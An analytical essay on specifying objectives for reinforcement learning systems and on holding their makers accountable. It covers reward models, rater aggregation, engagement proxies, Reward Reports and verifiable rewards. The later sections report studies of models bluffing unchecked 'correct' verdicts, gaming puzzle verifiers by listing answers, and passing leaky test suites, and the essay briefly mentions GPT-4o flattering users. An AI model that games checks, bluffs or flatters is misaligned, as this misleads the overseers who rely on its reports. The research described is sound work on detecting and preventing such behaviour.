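The objective now consists of the reward model's weights, which can number in the billions, and nobody can read from them how many minutes of staff time a closed ticket is worth. The company could still estimate that figure by using the model to score pairs of invented cases that differ only in how long the agent took and whether the ticket closed, much as a court might test a hiring program by changing one fact about an applicant. But somebody has to think of the test, and an outsider would need access to the model to run it.

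When people's ratings replace a reward formula, other decisions specify the objective. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that raters usually answer questions such as how well a response follows the user's instructions, or whether it is harmful, rather than reporting what they would like for themselves. The guidelines that define what counts as harmful are therefore a large part of the objective, and most people could read and dispute them.

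The choice of raters also matters. If most of them don't recognise certain antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their majority view will treat those tropes as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people a given harm affects most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it.

Then there is the question of how to combine ratings that conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that fitting one reward model to many people's choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Suppose ten raters compare three replies to a customer: a brief answer, a full answer, and the full answer with a sales pitch added. Six raters like the brief answer best, then the full one, then the pitch. The other four like the full answer best, then the pitch, then the brief one. The points are

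full answer: 6 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 14

brief answer: 6 × 2 = 12

sales pitch: 4 × 1 = 4.

If the raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model will score the full answer highest, even though six of the ten raters prefer the brief one. Without the sales pitch as an option, the brief answer would have won six to four.

The full answer may be a fair compromise, since no rater ranked it last. But it won because of a reply that no rater ranked first, and probably nobody at the company chose the voting rule or thought of it as a policy. A company can publish its guidelines, describe its raters and state how it combines their answers, and outsiders may find this easier to discuss than a discount factor. They would then know what the company asked its raters to do, but not what the reward model learned from the results.

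### What people do and what they want

Records of what people click and watch cost much less than ratings. A company that trains on such records usually relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions this assumption with the example of a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may wish the host would put the bowl somewhere else. A host who goes only by behaviour will refill it in either case.

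Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user views items such as videos one after another. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. After each item, the interest lasts with probability q. Once it has gone, the user gets nothing more from the session but stays for another item whenever the impulsive self wants one, which happens with probability p. The averages are

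items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and a user who expects the benefit to be negative stays away.

When v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, the user views five items and gains 5. If the platform switches to content that is harder to put down, raising p to 0.8, the user views nine items but gains only 1. If it improves the content, raising q to 8/9 and leaving p at 0, the user also views nine items but gains 9. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell whether the change helped the user.

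If a platform keeps raising p, sessions lengthen to ten items at p = 5/6, and by then the user gains nothing. If it raises p any further, the user quits. The platform fails its users in this way even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that it wants only to benefit them.

Engagement can still be useful evidence under the model, because some content becomes more valuable as it becomes more compelling. For that content, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. One could also object to treating the reflective self as the real one, since people sometimes enjoy an evening of videos they hadn't planned. The model shows how behaviour could mislead a platform, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

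Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

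Overall, participants rated the tweets chosen by the ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological list, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so extra time did not mean that people valued the political tweets more.

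These differences are modest and come from a single survey at one point in time, whose participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues also studied a ranking based on predictions, not a system that learned by trial and error. But rewarding a recommender for engagement would involve the same assumption about what engagement means, and would give the system more freedom to act on it.

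Asking people what they want has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's twenty or so tweets by stated preference, the selection became less angry and hostile. But hostility fell mostly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A larger pool of tweets might have given a better result.

People also form some of their preferences while using a system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, we cannot tell whether it respects people's choices or shapes what they come to want. If the support agent gave vague answers for long enough, customers might start rating highly any reply that mentioned their actual fault. Approval can also mislead in simpler ways, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update to GPT-4o flattered users.

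### The return to written aims

Companies that train on feedback now also describe in prose what they want. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* explains why feedback on conversations stopped being enough for the company. Most of the alignment training for its Claude 4 models used human feedback on chats and included no examples of tool use. This had worked for chatbots, but not for models that carry out tasks by themselves. When Anthropic repeated such training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct on a test of autonomous behaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

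Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, a statement of values that is the top-level guide to its training and behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, Anthropic wants Claude to understand why it should behave in certain ways, not just follow rules. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI tests them for compliance.

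*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) reports an experiment in training on written aims. The researchers started from desirable traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They gave a language model descriptions of a trait and a subject area, and it generated a realistic conversation with criteria for judging the reply. In one example, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease asks whether a trial the chatbot cited earlier is real. A good reply has to withdraw the claim, avoid inventing another citation and offer only statements the user can check.

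Jagadeesh and colleagues used these conversations for 5 per cent of one model's reinforcement learning data. They compared this model with one that had the same starting point and amount of computing but trained only on the standard data. The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In another run, training on health conversations alone improved results on 17 tests unrelated to health.

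This is encouraging evidence that written aims can affect behaviour well beyond the examples used in training. The company that produced it also chose the traits and built some of the tests, so an outside replication would help. In an analysis of OpenAI's models, the average correlation between alignment tests was only about 0.11. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this as a sign of some shared tendency, because it is higher than chance would produce, but it also means that a good result on one test is a poor guide to results on another. They do not claim to have found the right traits, and say that deciding which values AI systems should have requires public deliberation.

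The Decoder contrasts OpenAI's measured traits with Anthropic's principles and notes that nobody has compared the two approaches directly. The contrast may be too sharp, since both companies start from prose and must turn it into something a model can train on.

### Whether prose is explicit

Anyone can read "withdraw a claim you cannot verify" and disagree with it, so prose instructions are easier to challenge than most reward functions. But they leave trade-offs unsettled. An instruction to be prompt and thorough doesn't specify how much time a solved problem is worth, whereas the support desk's original reward valued a closed ticket at 20 minutes. If a language model grades replies against the instruction, its grades will imply a trade-off between time and solved problems that nobody wrote down and that may change from one ticket to the next.

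This weakens part of the case for explicit objectives. Abebe and colleagues and Coglianese relied on the fact that a program could not run on a phrase such as "best interests of the child". A language model can now take that phrase and return a score. The score may be poor, but the program will run, so an agency can go ahead without settling what it wants. Designers who value the discipline of writing a reward now have to impose it on themselves. They could, for instance, write down how their principles should apply to a few dozen hard cases, then check how the system handles them.

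### Preferences or standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to an idea behind much of this work, that a system should aim to satisfy people's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, says the underlying assumption is that a machine matching people's preferences must also match their values.

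A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. A customer may choose a refund over a repair because she needs the money this week, or because she no longer trusts the company to do repairs. Her next choice could depend on which reason she had. People's preferences also change over time and respond to what others around them want, so past choices can be a poor guide to what would help someone later.

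Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead aim to meet the standards that suit its role, as agreed by everyone with a stake in them. A good assistant would admit that some options are hard to compare and leave the choice to the user, and it would refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf. The researchers add that companies already do something like this without describing it that way. A rater who judges whether a reply is harmful applies a standard, so the rating is evidence about that standard more than about the rater's own wishes.

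Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several replies from the other side. One is to satisfy informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more and had thought longer. This deals with ignorance and haste, but it helps less when her values themselves change, or when she has learned to want little because little was available. In those cases, neither set of preferences is better informed than the other.

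When a system serves a group, defenders can cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the system itself satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely, and that the system prefers any option that everybody prefers. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights, although Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. It also depends on axioms, such as completeness, that critics of a single reward reject.

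Defenders can also reply that a company setting standards still has to collect people's judgements about what makes a good assistant and decide what to do when they conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would treat those judgements as information rather than votes, and would not always average them. For example, if most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, their approach might give the copyright holders a veto. On the support desk, customers may want faults fixed, staff may want difficult tickets to reach them with proper notes, and the owners may want lower costs. Calling the outcome a standard doesn't determine how much each group's view should count, but it does give those groups grounds to ask the company for its reasons.

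## The case that accountability must come from people and institutions

Customers and staff who have grounds to ask the support-desk company for its reasons may still get no reply. Clearer rewards, better proxies and reward models trained on people's judgements don't oblige anyone to answer. Scholars of accountability tend to start from the obligation to answer, and ask who owes an explanation to whom.

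### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences, which can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity. A minister is accountable to parliament in this sense, and a doctor to a disciplinary board. Publishing information is not enough by itself, because no particular body has to examine it.

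The training loop reproduces only part of this. Suppose the support agent ignores a ticket in March, the customer complains, and the reward function deducts points. The policy is the nearest thing to an actor, and it faces a consequence, since the update makes it less likely to ignore similar tickets, but it doesn't explain why it ignored this one. The reward function, which stands where the forum should be, applies a rule that somebody fixed in advance. It has no way to check whether the ticket was a duplicate or whether the rule treats this customer fairly. The update doesn't compensate the customer or penalize the manager who set the time penalty.

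An agent built on a language model could explain its actions if the company asked, and another model could question it. But the explanation might not give the real cause of those actions, and even an accurate one would come from a system that had no part in setting the time penalty.

A reinforcement learning loop imposes consequences much more reliably than most institutions do. This can serve one of the three purposes Bovens gave for accountability, which is to help organisations learn from their mistakes, but only where the reward reflects the mistake. A policy update does not serve the other two purposes, which are to let citizens control the people who act for them and to prevent abuses of power.

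### Four barriers, old and new

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. The first is the problem of "many hands", which she illustrated with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, poor testing, missing hardware safeguards and a manufacturer that was slow to respond, so no one person had obviously caused the deaths and injuries. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum applied all four barriers to machine learning.

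Machine learning increases the number of people involved, because developers build on datasets, software tools and trained models made by others. In the support desk example, one company may have trained the underlying language model, a contractor may have written the reward, and an engineer may have set the discount factor without telling the manager, who chose the time penalty.

Nissenbaum's next barrier was the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which makes the harm they cause seem like no one's fault. Cooper and colleagues see the same habit when developers blame a model's mistakes on unavoidable statistical error. Developers could use research on rewards as a similar excuse. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable in principle, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called misspecified rewards largely unavoidable. But neither result excuses a company that never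 checked whether its agent was solving problems.

People also blame the computer. Cooper and colleagues observe that this is easier when people talk about an algorithm as if it made its own decisions, and reinforcement learning probably encourages such talk by describing "agents" that "choose actions". The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies have long claimed strong property rights in their programs while using licences to disclaim responsibility for what the programs do. With machine learning, they can also keep their models and data secret, which deprives an injured person of the evidence she would need.

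A written reward makes it hard to blame the computer for neglecting customers, because the formula shows that somebody set a penalty at which neglect scored best. But the formula doesn't identify who chose or approved the penalty, and it has no effect on a licence that disclaims liability.

### Whether learning systems open a responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning in use can predict its behaviour. When such a machine does harm, he concluded, nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed, however well the people involved were organised. The argument applies well to reinforcement learning, because the designer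 leaves the system to find its own behaviour.

Deborah Johnson, who works on engineering ethics, disagreed in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argued that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people assign responsibility, not on the technology alone. Designers and companies decide whether to release a system whose behaviour they can't fully predict, and a society can insist that whoever releases one answers for the results.

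The two disagree about what someone has to foresee. The support-desk manager could have predicted that an agent with a high time penalty might ignore somebody, even though she could not have predicted that it would ignore this customer in March. If foreseeing that sort of risk is enough, most of the responsibility gap closes. Matthias's argument keeps some force where even the type of harm was a surprise, and in those cases it may be wrong to blame anyone.

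Even then, Bovens's definition requires an actor to explain its conduct before anyone decides whether it was at fault. A company can owe a customer an account of what happened, and perhaps compensation, even if no employee deserves blame. I think this makes a gap in accountability easier to close than a gap in blame.

The law makes a related distinction between strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, as Gilbert and colleagues explain in their 2022 white paper, a producer is responsible for the harm its system does, whatever the designers intended. A negligence claim succeeds only if the designers acted irresponsibly given harms they could have foreseen and prevented, so unpredictable behaviour is a much bigger obstacle here than under strict liability. To address this, Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers record their choices and expectations before the system runs,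 in a document called a Reward Report.

### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert, Lambert, Dean and Zick proposed Reward Reports in the white paper and developed them with Aaron Snoswell in the 2023 paper of that name. They start from the premise that a learning system is involved in three kinds of feedback.

In **control feedback**, what a system observes affects what it does. A chatbot's replies, for example, change with the conversation even though the model stays the same.

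**Behaviour feedback** runs from data to the policy. It includes the automatic policy update and cases where engineers retrain a model on what its users did.

**Exogenous feedback** happens when the world outside a system changes in response to it. If customers discover that a support agent answers immediately when a message mentions a lawyer, they may start mentioning lawyers in every message. The agent's training data then reflects customer habits that the agent caused.

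A designer could in principle bring such effects inside the model by observing more and planning further ahead. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this completely, and think some exogenous feedback is unavoidable. Their main reason for wanting a document that designers keep revising is that nobody can list every effect at the start.

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues point out that when engineers retrain an ordinary prediction model by hand, they have an occasion to look at what it has been doing and decide what to change. Reinforcement learning automates that step. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the job of judging the system's behaviour then passes to managers, courts and regulators, who may not know that they have it.

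### What a Reward Report contains

The template has six parts:

1. **System details:** who runs the system, when this reward is in force and whom to contact.
2. **Optimisation intent:** the goal, the reason for using a learning system, the metrics and any known ways of hacking the reward.
3. **Institutional interface:** which organisations and other groups the system affects, whether it explains its decisions, and how people can contest them.
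4. **Implementation:** how the designers built the reward, how they measure its components, and how often they retrain.
5. **Evaluation:** what tests they ran, what standards the system must meet, and how far the tests predict its behaviour in use.
6. **System maintenance:** when people will revisit the report, what would make them do so sooner, and what they have changed.

The second part separates performance metrics from oversight metrics. Performance metrics are the quantities in the reward and any others the designers use to tune the system. Oversight metrics are quantities the designers monitor but don't optimise, and the designers have to explain why each one matters and why they left it out of the reward. For the support desk, closed tickets and minutes spent would be performance metrics, and the monthly phone calls to 200 customers would supply an oversight metric. If the manager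 began using the calls to choose between versions of the agent, she would have to relist them under performance metrics, and readers would see the change.

The sixth part includes update triggers, which are events that should reopen the report ahead of schedule. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a trigger might be a metric crossing a safety threshold, or an audit called by a group that has the power to demand one. The template doesn't require anyone to have that power, but an audit right would come closer to Bovens's forum than anything else in the template, because people outside the company could use it to make the company answer to them.

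The changelog in a Reward Report records each change people make to the objective after seeing what the reward produced, with the date and the reason. "Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" describes the changelog as the main difference between a Reward Report and other machine learning documentation.

### A changelog at a motorway exit

To show how a changelog might work, Gilbert and colleagues invented one for a system meant to smooth out stop-and-go traffic by advising self-driving cars near a motorway exit between Oakland and Berkeley. In their example, California's transport department, Caltrans, runs the system and meets the two cities' public works departments about every six weeks.

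The reward at each moment is

25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (total shortfall in following gaps),

where v is the speed of traffic in metres per second, and a gap of less than one second behind the vehicle ahead counts as a shortfall. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two of the cars each follow half a second too closely, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 = 19.9. The report also translates the discount factor of 0.999 into plainer terms, as a reward that loses half its weight in slightly over two minutes. Anyone could see from this that the system gives almost no weight to what happens in the neighbourhood an hour later.

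The system goes live in January 2021. In April, Caltrans tells the cities that it has been slowing traffic around diesel vehicles. The officials add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but leave the reward alone, since they have seen no rise in accidents or drivers' complaints. In mid-May they note that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit, but change nothing. Four weeks later, residents complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on the streets around Emeryville, a neighbouring city. The cities call an emergency meeting, where Caltrans consults the changelog and concludes that its system has been driving the vehicles away from the exit. The officials then set up a task force.

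These events are fictional, so they are not evidence of how real officials would behave, but they are still instructive. The record helped the officials find the cause quickly. The oversight metric had changed before the emergency meeting, but nobody acted on it until residents complained. Oakland and Berkeley had the formal right to contest the system, but many of the complaints concerned a city that had no seat at the meetings. Caltrans, whose conduct is under review, also decides which public comments go into later reports. A stricter reviewer would probably want somebody else to make that decision.

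### What the BlenderBot 3 report turned up

The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and said would improve through feedback from its users. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for it with help from Meta's team.

Meta had already published a model card, a standard short document that describes a trained model's recommended uses, test results and known ethical problems at one point in time. The Reward Report raised questions about what would happen next: how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation.

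They found no public answers to several of their questions. Meta had not said how often it would retrain BlenderBot 3, and its criteria for doing so were unclear. The design team had not named any event that would trigger a review. The authors could only guess that a scandal might, like the one over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had coaxed into producing offensive posts. A user who objected to a reply could vote it down or raise the matter on the project's code-sharing page, where response times varied widely, but there seemed to be no single person to contact.

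They also found reasons to doubt the feedback itself. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 4 per cent of the largest model's messages and marked about 1 per cent as off topic. If people vote only on exceptional replies, the true share of poor ones could be much higher. The people Meta paid to test the chatbot before release had conversations of only 15 messages and were less likely than ordinary users to call a reply rude. A company could put such figures on a model card, but they matter more in a Reward Report because Meta intended to train on this feedback, so gaps in it could affect later versions.

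Gilbert and colleagues argue that even if Meta had issued a new model card with each version, the cards would not have recorded why the designers chose a learning system, what they expected from it or what evidence would change their minds.

The report has gaps of its own. One section lists users' votes among the performance metrics, while another describes the reward as minimising safety risk, so it is hard to tell what the system was optimising. The field for how the designers measured the reward's components is blank. A template can therefore include a field for measurement, and capable people can fill in the rest, without anyone establishing how the measuring was done. Still, readers can see from the blank field that this information is missing, which they cannot do with most companies' documents.

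### Who would compel a report, and who would read it

Reward Reports are voluntary. In Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, part of an online course, Lambert writes that the companies behind some of the most influential systems are "largely without regulation, so the burden of documentation falls on the public". He invites volunteers to write reports and post them in a public collection. But volunteers can't see a private company's reward function. Even for BlenderBot 3, which had public code and a cooperative team, important questions went unanswered.

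A fuller report in the same paper covers MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. It gives the formula for ranking films, 90 per cent predicted rating and 10 per cent recent popularity, and notes that earlier versions used the rating alone. Users can choose between recommendation models and complain to the designers on a forum. This much detail was available because the researchers had published the site's history. Commercial companies with more at stake have less reason to publish theirs.

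There is little public sign that anyone else has adopted the format since 2023. On the project's website, Gilbert and colleagues list no company or agency that uses it, and in January 2026 the team page still gave a co-author's plans for summer 2021. They also announced a conference workshop where participants would write example reports and suggest refinements. A neglected website is weak evidence that nobody else uses the format, and an organisation could be keeping such reports privately. Private reports might improve a company's decisions, but they would not make it accountable to anyone outside.

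The white paper names three audiences: regulators of trade and commerce, agencies that set standards for fields such as transport and medicine, and civil society groups that look for harms the designers missed. All three could use a report to decide what questions to ask, but only some of them could require answers.

The consequences of a bad report depend mostly on the courts. Gilbert and colleagues call the reports "design receipts", which an injured person could use to connect a harm to a decision. They imagine a fleet of self-driving cars that learns to game the traffic signals in a residential area. If the designers saw this behaviour and failed to document it, they may be at fault. If they documented it and the city let the fleet run anyway, the planners may be responsible. If the fleet's managers hid the report, the responsibility may be theirs. An outsider who knows only that the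 cars gamed the signals can't tell which of these happened.

A candid report makes harm easier to foresee, and the white paper proposes that courts use that foresight when deciding who was negligent. A company that writes "the agent may learn to ignore difficult customers" has therefore supplied evidence against itself. While reports remain voluntary, its lawyers may advise a vaguer one or none at all. They would have less reason to do so if courts treated a missing report as a failing in itself, or if a law required one.

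### Bringing public bodies in before training

In a more ambitious proposal, Gilbert and colleagues also call for courts, government agencies and non-governmental organisations to "play more active roles in RL specification and evaluation". They argue that no company has a complete list of what matters to the people who live in a city, so a self-driving car company should not be left to work out the right reward from its own data, even if an engineer might think that more efficient. Residents often discover and express what they want by complaining, boycotting a service or changing the zoning laws. A company that treats these actions as inefficiencies would remove residents' means of saying that its objective is wrong.

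They match each kind of feedback to a branch of law. Control feedback goes with antitrust law, because a company that manages a whole city's traffic may gain power over who can use the roads. Regulators could treat its fleet as a common carrier, with a duty to serve everyone fairly, and a third party could set or oversee what counts as good performance, so outsiders would help write the objective. Behaviour feedback goes with liability law, for harms that come from what a system has learned.

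The white paper pairs exogenous feedback with administrative law, which requires public agencies to give reasons for serious decisions. It gives the example of a government using a vendor's system to decide which businesses to close during an epidemic. The officials don't know what the system optimises, and the vendor doesn't know enough about public health to judge when its advice is sound. A report could record what direction the officials gave and which choices the vendor made for them. The white paper also draws on a suggestion by the scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that when a private system performs a government function, courts should hold it to the constitutional limits on government. One of their tests is whether that function has traditionally and exclusively belonged to the state.

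The authors hope that, in the long run, public authorities will certify systems for safety-critical fields and the systems' designers will become more like civil engineers, whose credentials the public has reason to trust.

Public bodies may not be ready for this. Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, so they are better placed to judge an objective than to help draft one. Agencies can act earlier, but in the survey that Mulligan and Bamberger report, most had no record of what problem their existing software was meant to solve. An agency that helps set an objective may also be reluctant to condemn it. If a transport department approves the weight given to traffic speed and the neighbours later suffer for it, the department would be judging its own decision. Somebody else should therefore have the power to question both the department and the company.

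## Whether automatically checked tasks avoid the problem

Automatically checked tasks give optimists about explicit objectives their best case, because the measure seems to be the intended outcome itself rather than a proxy. A program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run software the model has written against tests. No public body is needed to decide whether a sum is correct, whereas residents and a transport department may disagree for years about what a traffic system should achieve.

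In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He expected AI eventually to solve every solvable task that is easy to check. Checking often takes much less work than doing. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, even if it took an hour to solve. But Wei counts a task as easy to check only if the check closely tracks the quality of the result. Checking whether a ticket is closed doesn't meet that condition, so he could fairly say that the support desk's work was never easy to check in his sense.

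### Training on answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, applies this idea to language models. Where companies once relied on a reward model trained on people's judgements, they use a verifier, a program or model that checks each output automatically and issues the reward. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
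2. The verifier gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. It makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Only comparisons within a group matter, and this affects which verifier mistakes do harm.

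RLVR became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) credit R1 with showing that the method could produce a model close to the best available at relatively low cost, and with less risk of reward hacking than a learned reward model. They also report that RLVR raised the average score of a small model, with 8 billion parameters, from 0.49 to 0.90 on Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of short programming exercises. Some of that gain may have come from learning to finish within the length limit and to format the code properly.

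### What a right answer leaves out

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. Guessing has the higher average reward however small the chance of being right, although most people would rather hear "I don't know" than a confident answer that is wrong nine times in ten. The verifier marks every answer correctly, so the problem is in the reward, which is the same for a wrong answer as for "I don't know".

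A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses k points and the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns

c − k(1 − c),

which is more than zero only when c is above k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with k = 3 when it is more than 75 per cent likely. So somebody has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than none. The right figure for a pub quiz would be reckless for a drug dose, and no answer key contains it. This is the same sort of judgement as the support desk's 20 minutes per ticket.

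A penalty can also be too large. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on grade-school mathematics with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. Before this training, the model was right about 70 per cent of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward at a penalty of 0.70/0.30, or roughly 2.3. When the penalty was about 3, the model kept answering. At about 9, it almost always said "I don't know", even on problems it could have solved.

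### When training teaches a model to bluff

Tests can show that a program is faulty but, in general, not that it is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov mainly ask what happens when a model is rewarded for making either claim. Their model reads a program and can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which is rewarded without being checked. If the program has a fault that the tests miss, answering "correct" is a bluff that is always rewarded.

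Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a confirmed failure, and p the share of the model's attempts that the checker confirms. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so honesty should survive if

pr/b > 1.

For one of the code models, p was 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

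Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, two code models and the mathematics problems. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest response in at most 20 per cent of the relevant cases. Some runs slightly below 1 also recovered, because the model got better at producing evidence that the checker would accept. To test whether the checking itself mattered, they compared these runs with others that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the average rate the checker would have rewarded them at the start. In nine matched pairs with ratios below 1, five of the checked runs stayed honest, while all nine randomly rewarded runs collapsed.

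Raising the reward for confirmed bugs helps only up to a point, beyond which the models reject too many correct programs. After 100 training steps at a ratio of 3, one code model judged 45 per cent of correct programs to be correct, down from 80 per cent before training, and the other judged 52 per cent to be correct, down from 74 per cent.

The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the estimated thresholds rest on a single run. For code, the experiments place the threshold only between 0.95 and 2. The researchers also withheld tests that would have exposed the bugs, to simulate bugs that real tests miss. Their results show how a partly checked reward can teach bluffing, but not how often this happens in commercial training. In one set of logic puzzles, though, they could rule out that the model bluffed simply because it lacked the relevant information. A classifier fitted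 to the model's internal activations before training could still separate the two kinds of puzzle after the model had stopped reporting the difference.

### Passing without finding the rule

A verifier can also accept an answer that misses the point of the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle lists some trains, describes their cars and states which trains go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks whether the rule correctly sorts the trains in the puzzle. A model can pass without finding a general rule, by listing which individual trains go east.

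To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and changed nothing else. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list of train names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed the one with renamed trains.

OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano took a shortcut on 368 of 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini did so on 83 at its highest effort setting, 32 at the medium setting and none at the lowest, so some of the extra computing went into finding ways round the task. The full GPT-5 took a shortcut on 4. It found a genuine rule for half of the hardest puzzles, compared with 14 per cent for the chat version of GPT-5, which the researchers presume did not have RLVR training. On this evidence, RLVR greatly improved reasoning but also trained some models to take shortcuts.

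None of the models trained without RLVR took a shortcut. But two of the three Olmo models, whose developers publish their training methods, were trained with RLVR and took none either. The third had more of the same training and took 13 shortcuts. Comparing finished models can't establish what caused the shortcuts, especially because the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models.

They therefore trained two copies of one 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. In the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the ordinary score and the score with renamed trains rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained with renamed trains showed almost no gap. This is good evidence that the verifier caused the shortcuts,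 although it comes from one model and one family of puzzles. Fixing the verifier also took little work once somebody had noticed that a list could pass.

### How often trusted tests are wrong

Software tests try a program on only a few inputs, so a wrong program may pass. Researchers often measure coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults that developers screened for quality. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reports that Shreshth Rajan audited this collection and another called R2E-Gym. Between 25 and 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks, depending on the collection, had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. Rajan also examined 134 public submissions by models and found inflated pass rates on the tasks with these flawed tests.

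Rajan measured only the tests. Zhang studied what happens to a model that trains on them, and registered the design and main predictions in advance. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems with their original tests, about three per problem, and another copy on the same problems with about a hundred newer tests per problem instead. Zhang repeated each 400-step run five times and scored both copies on unfamiliar problems using the larger sets of tests.

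The weak original tests made training look much better than it was, but they did little measurable damage to the model's ability. The copy that used them earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other copy and scored 0.20 points lower on the unfamiliar problems. Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points.

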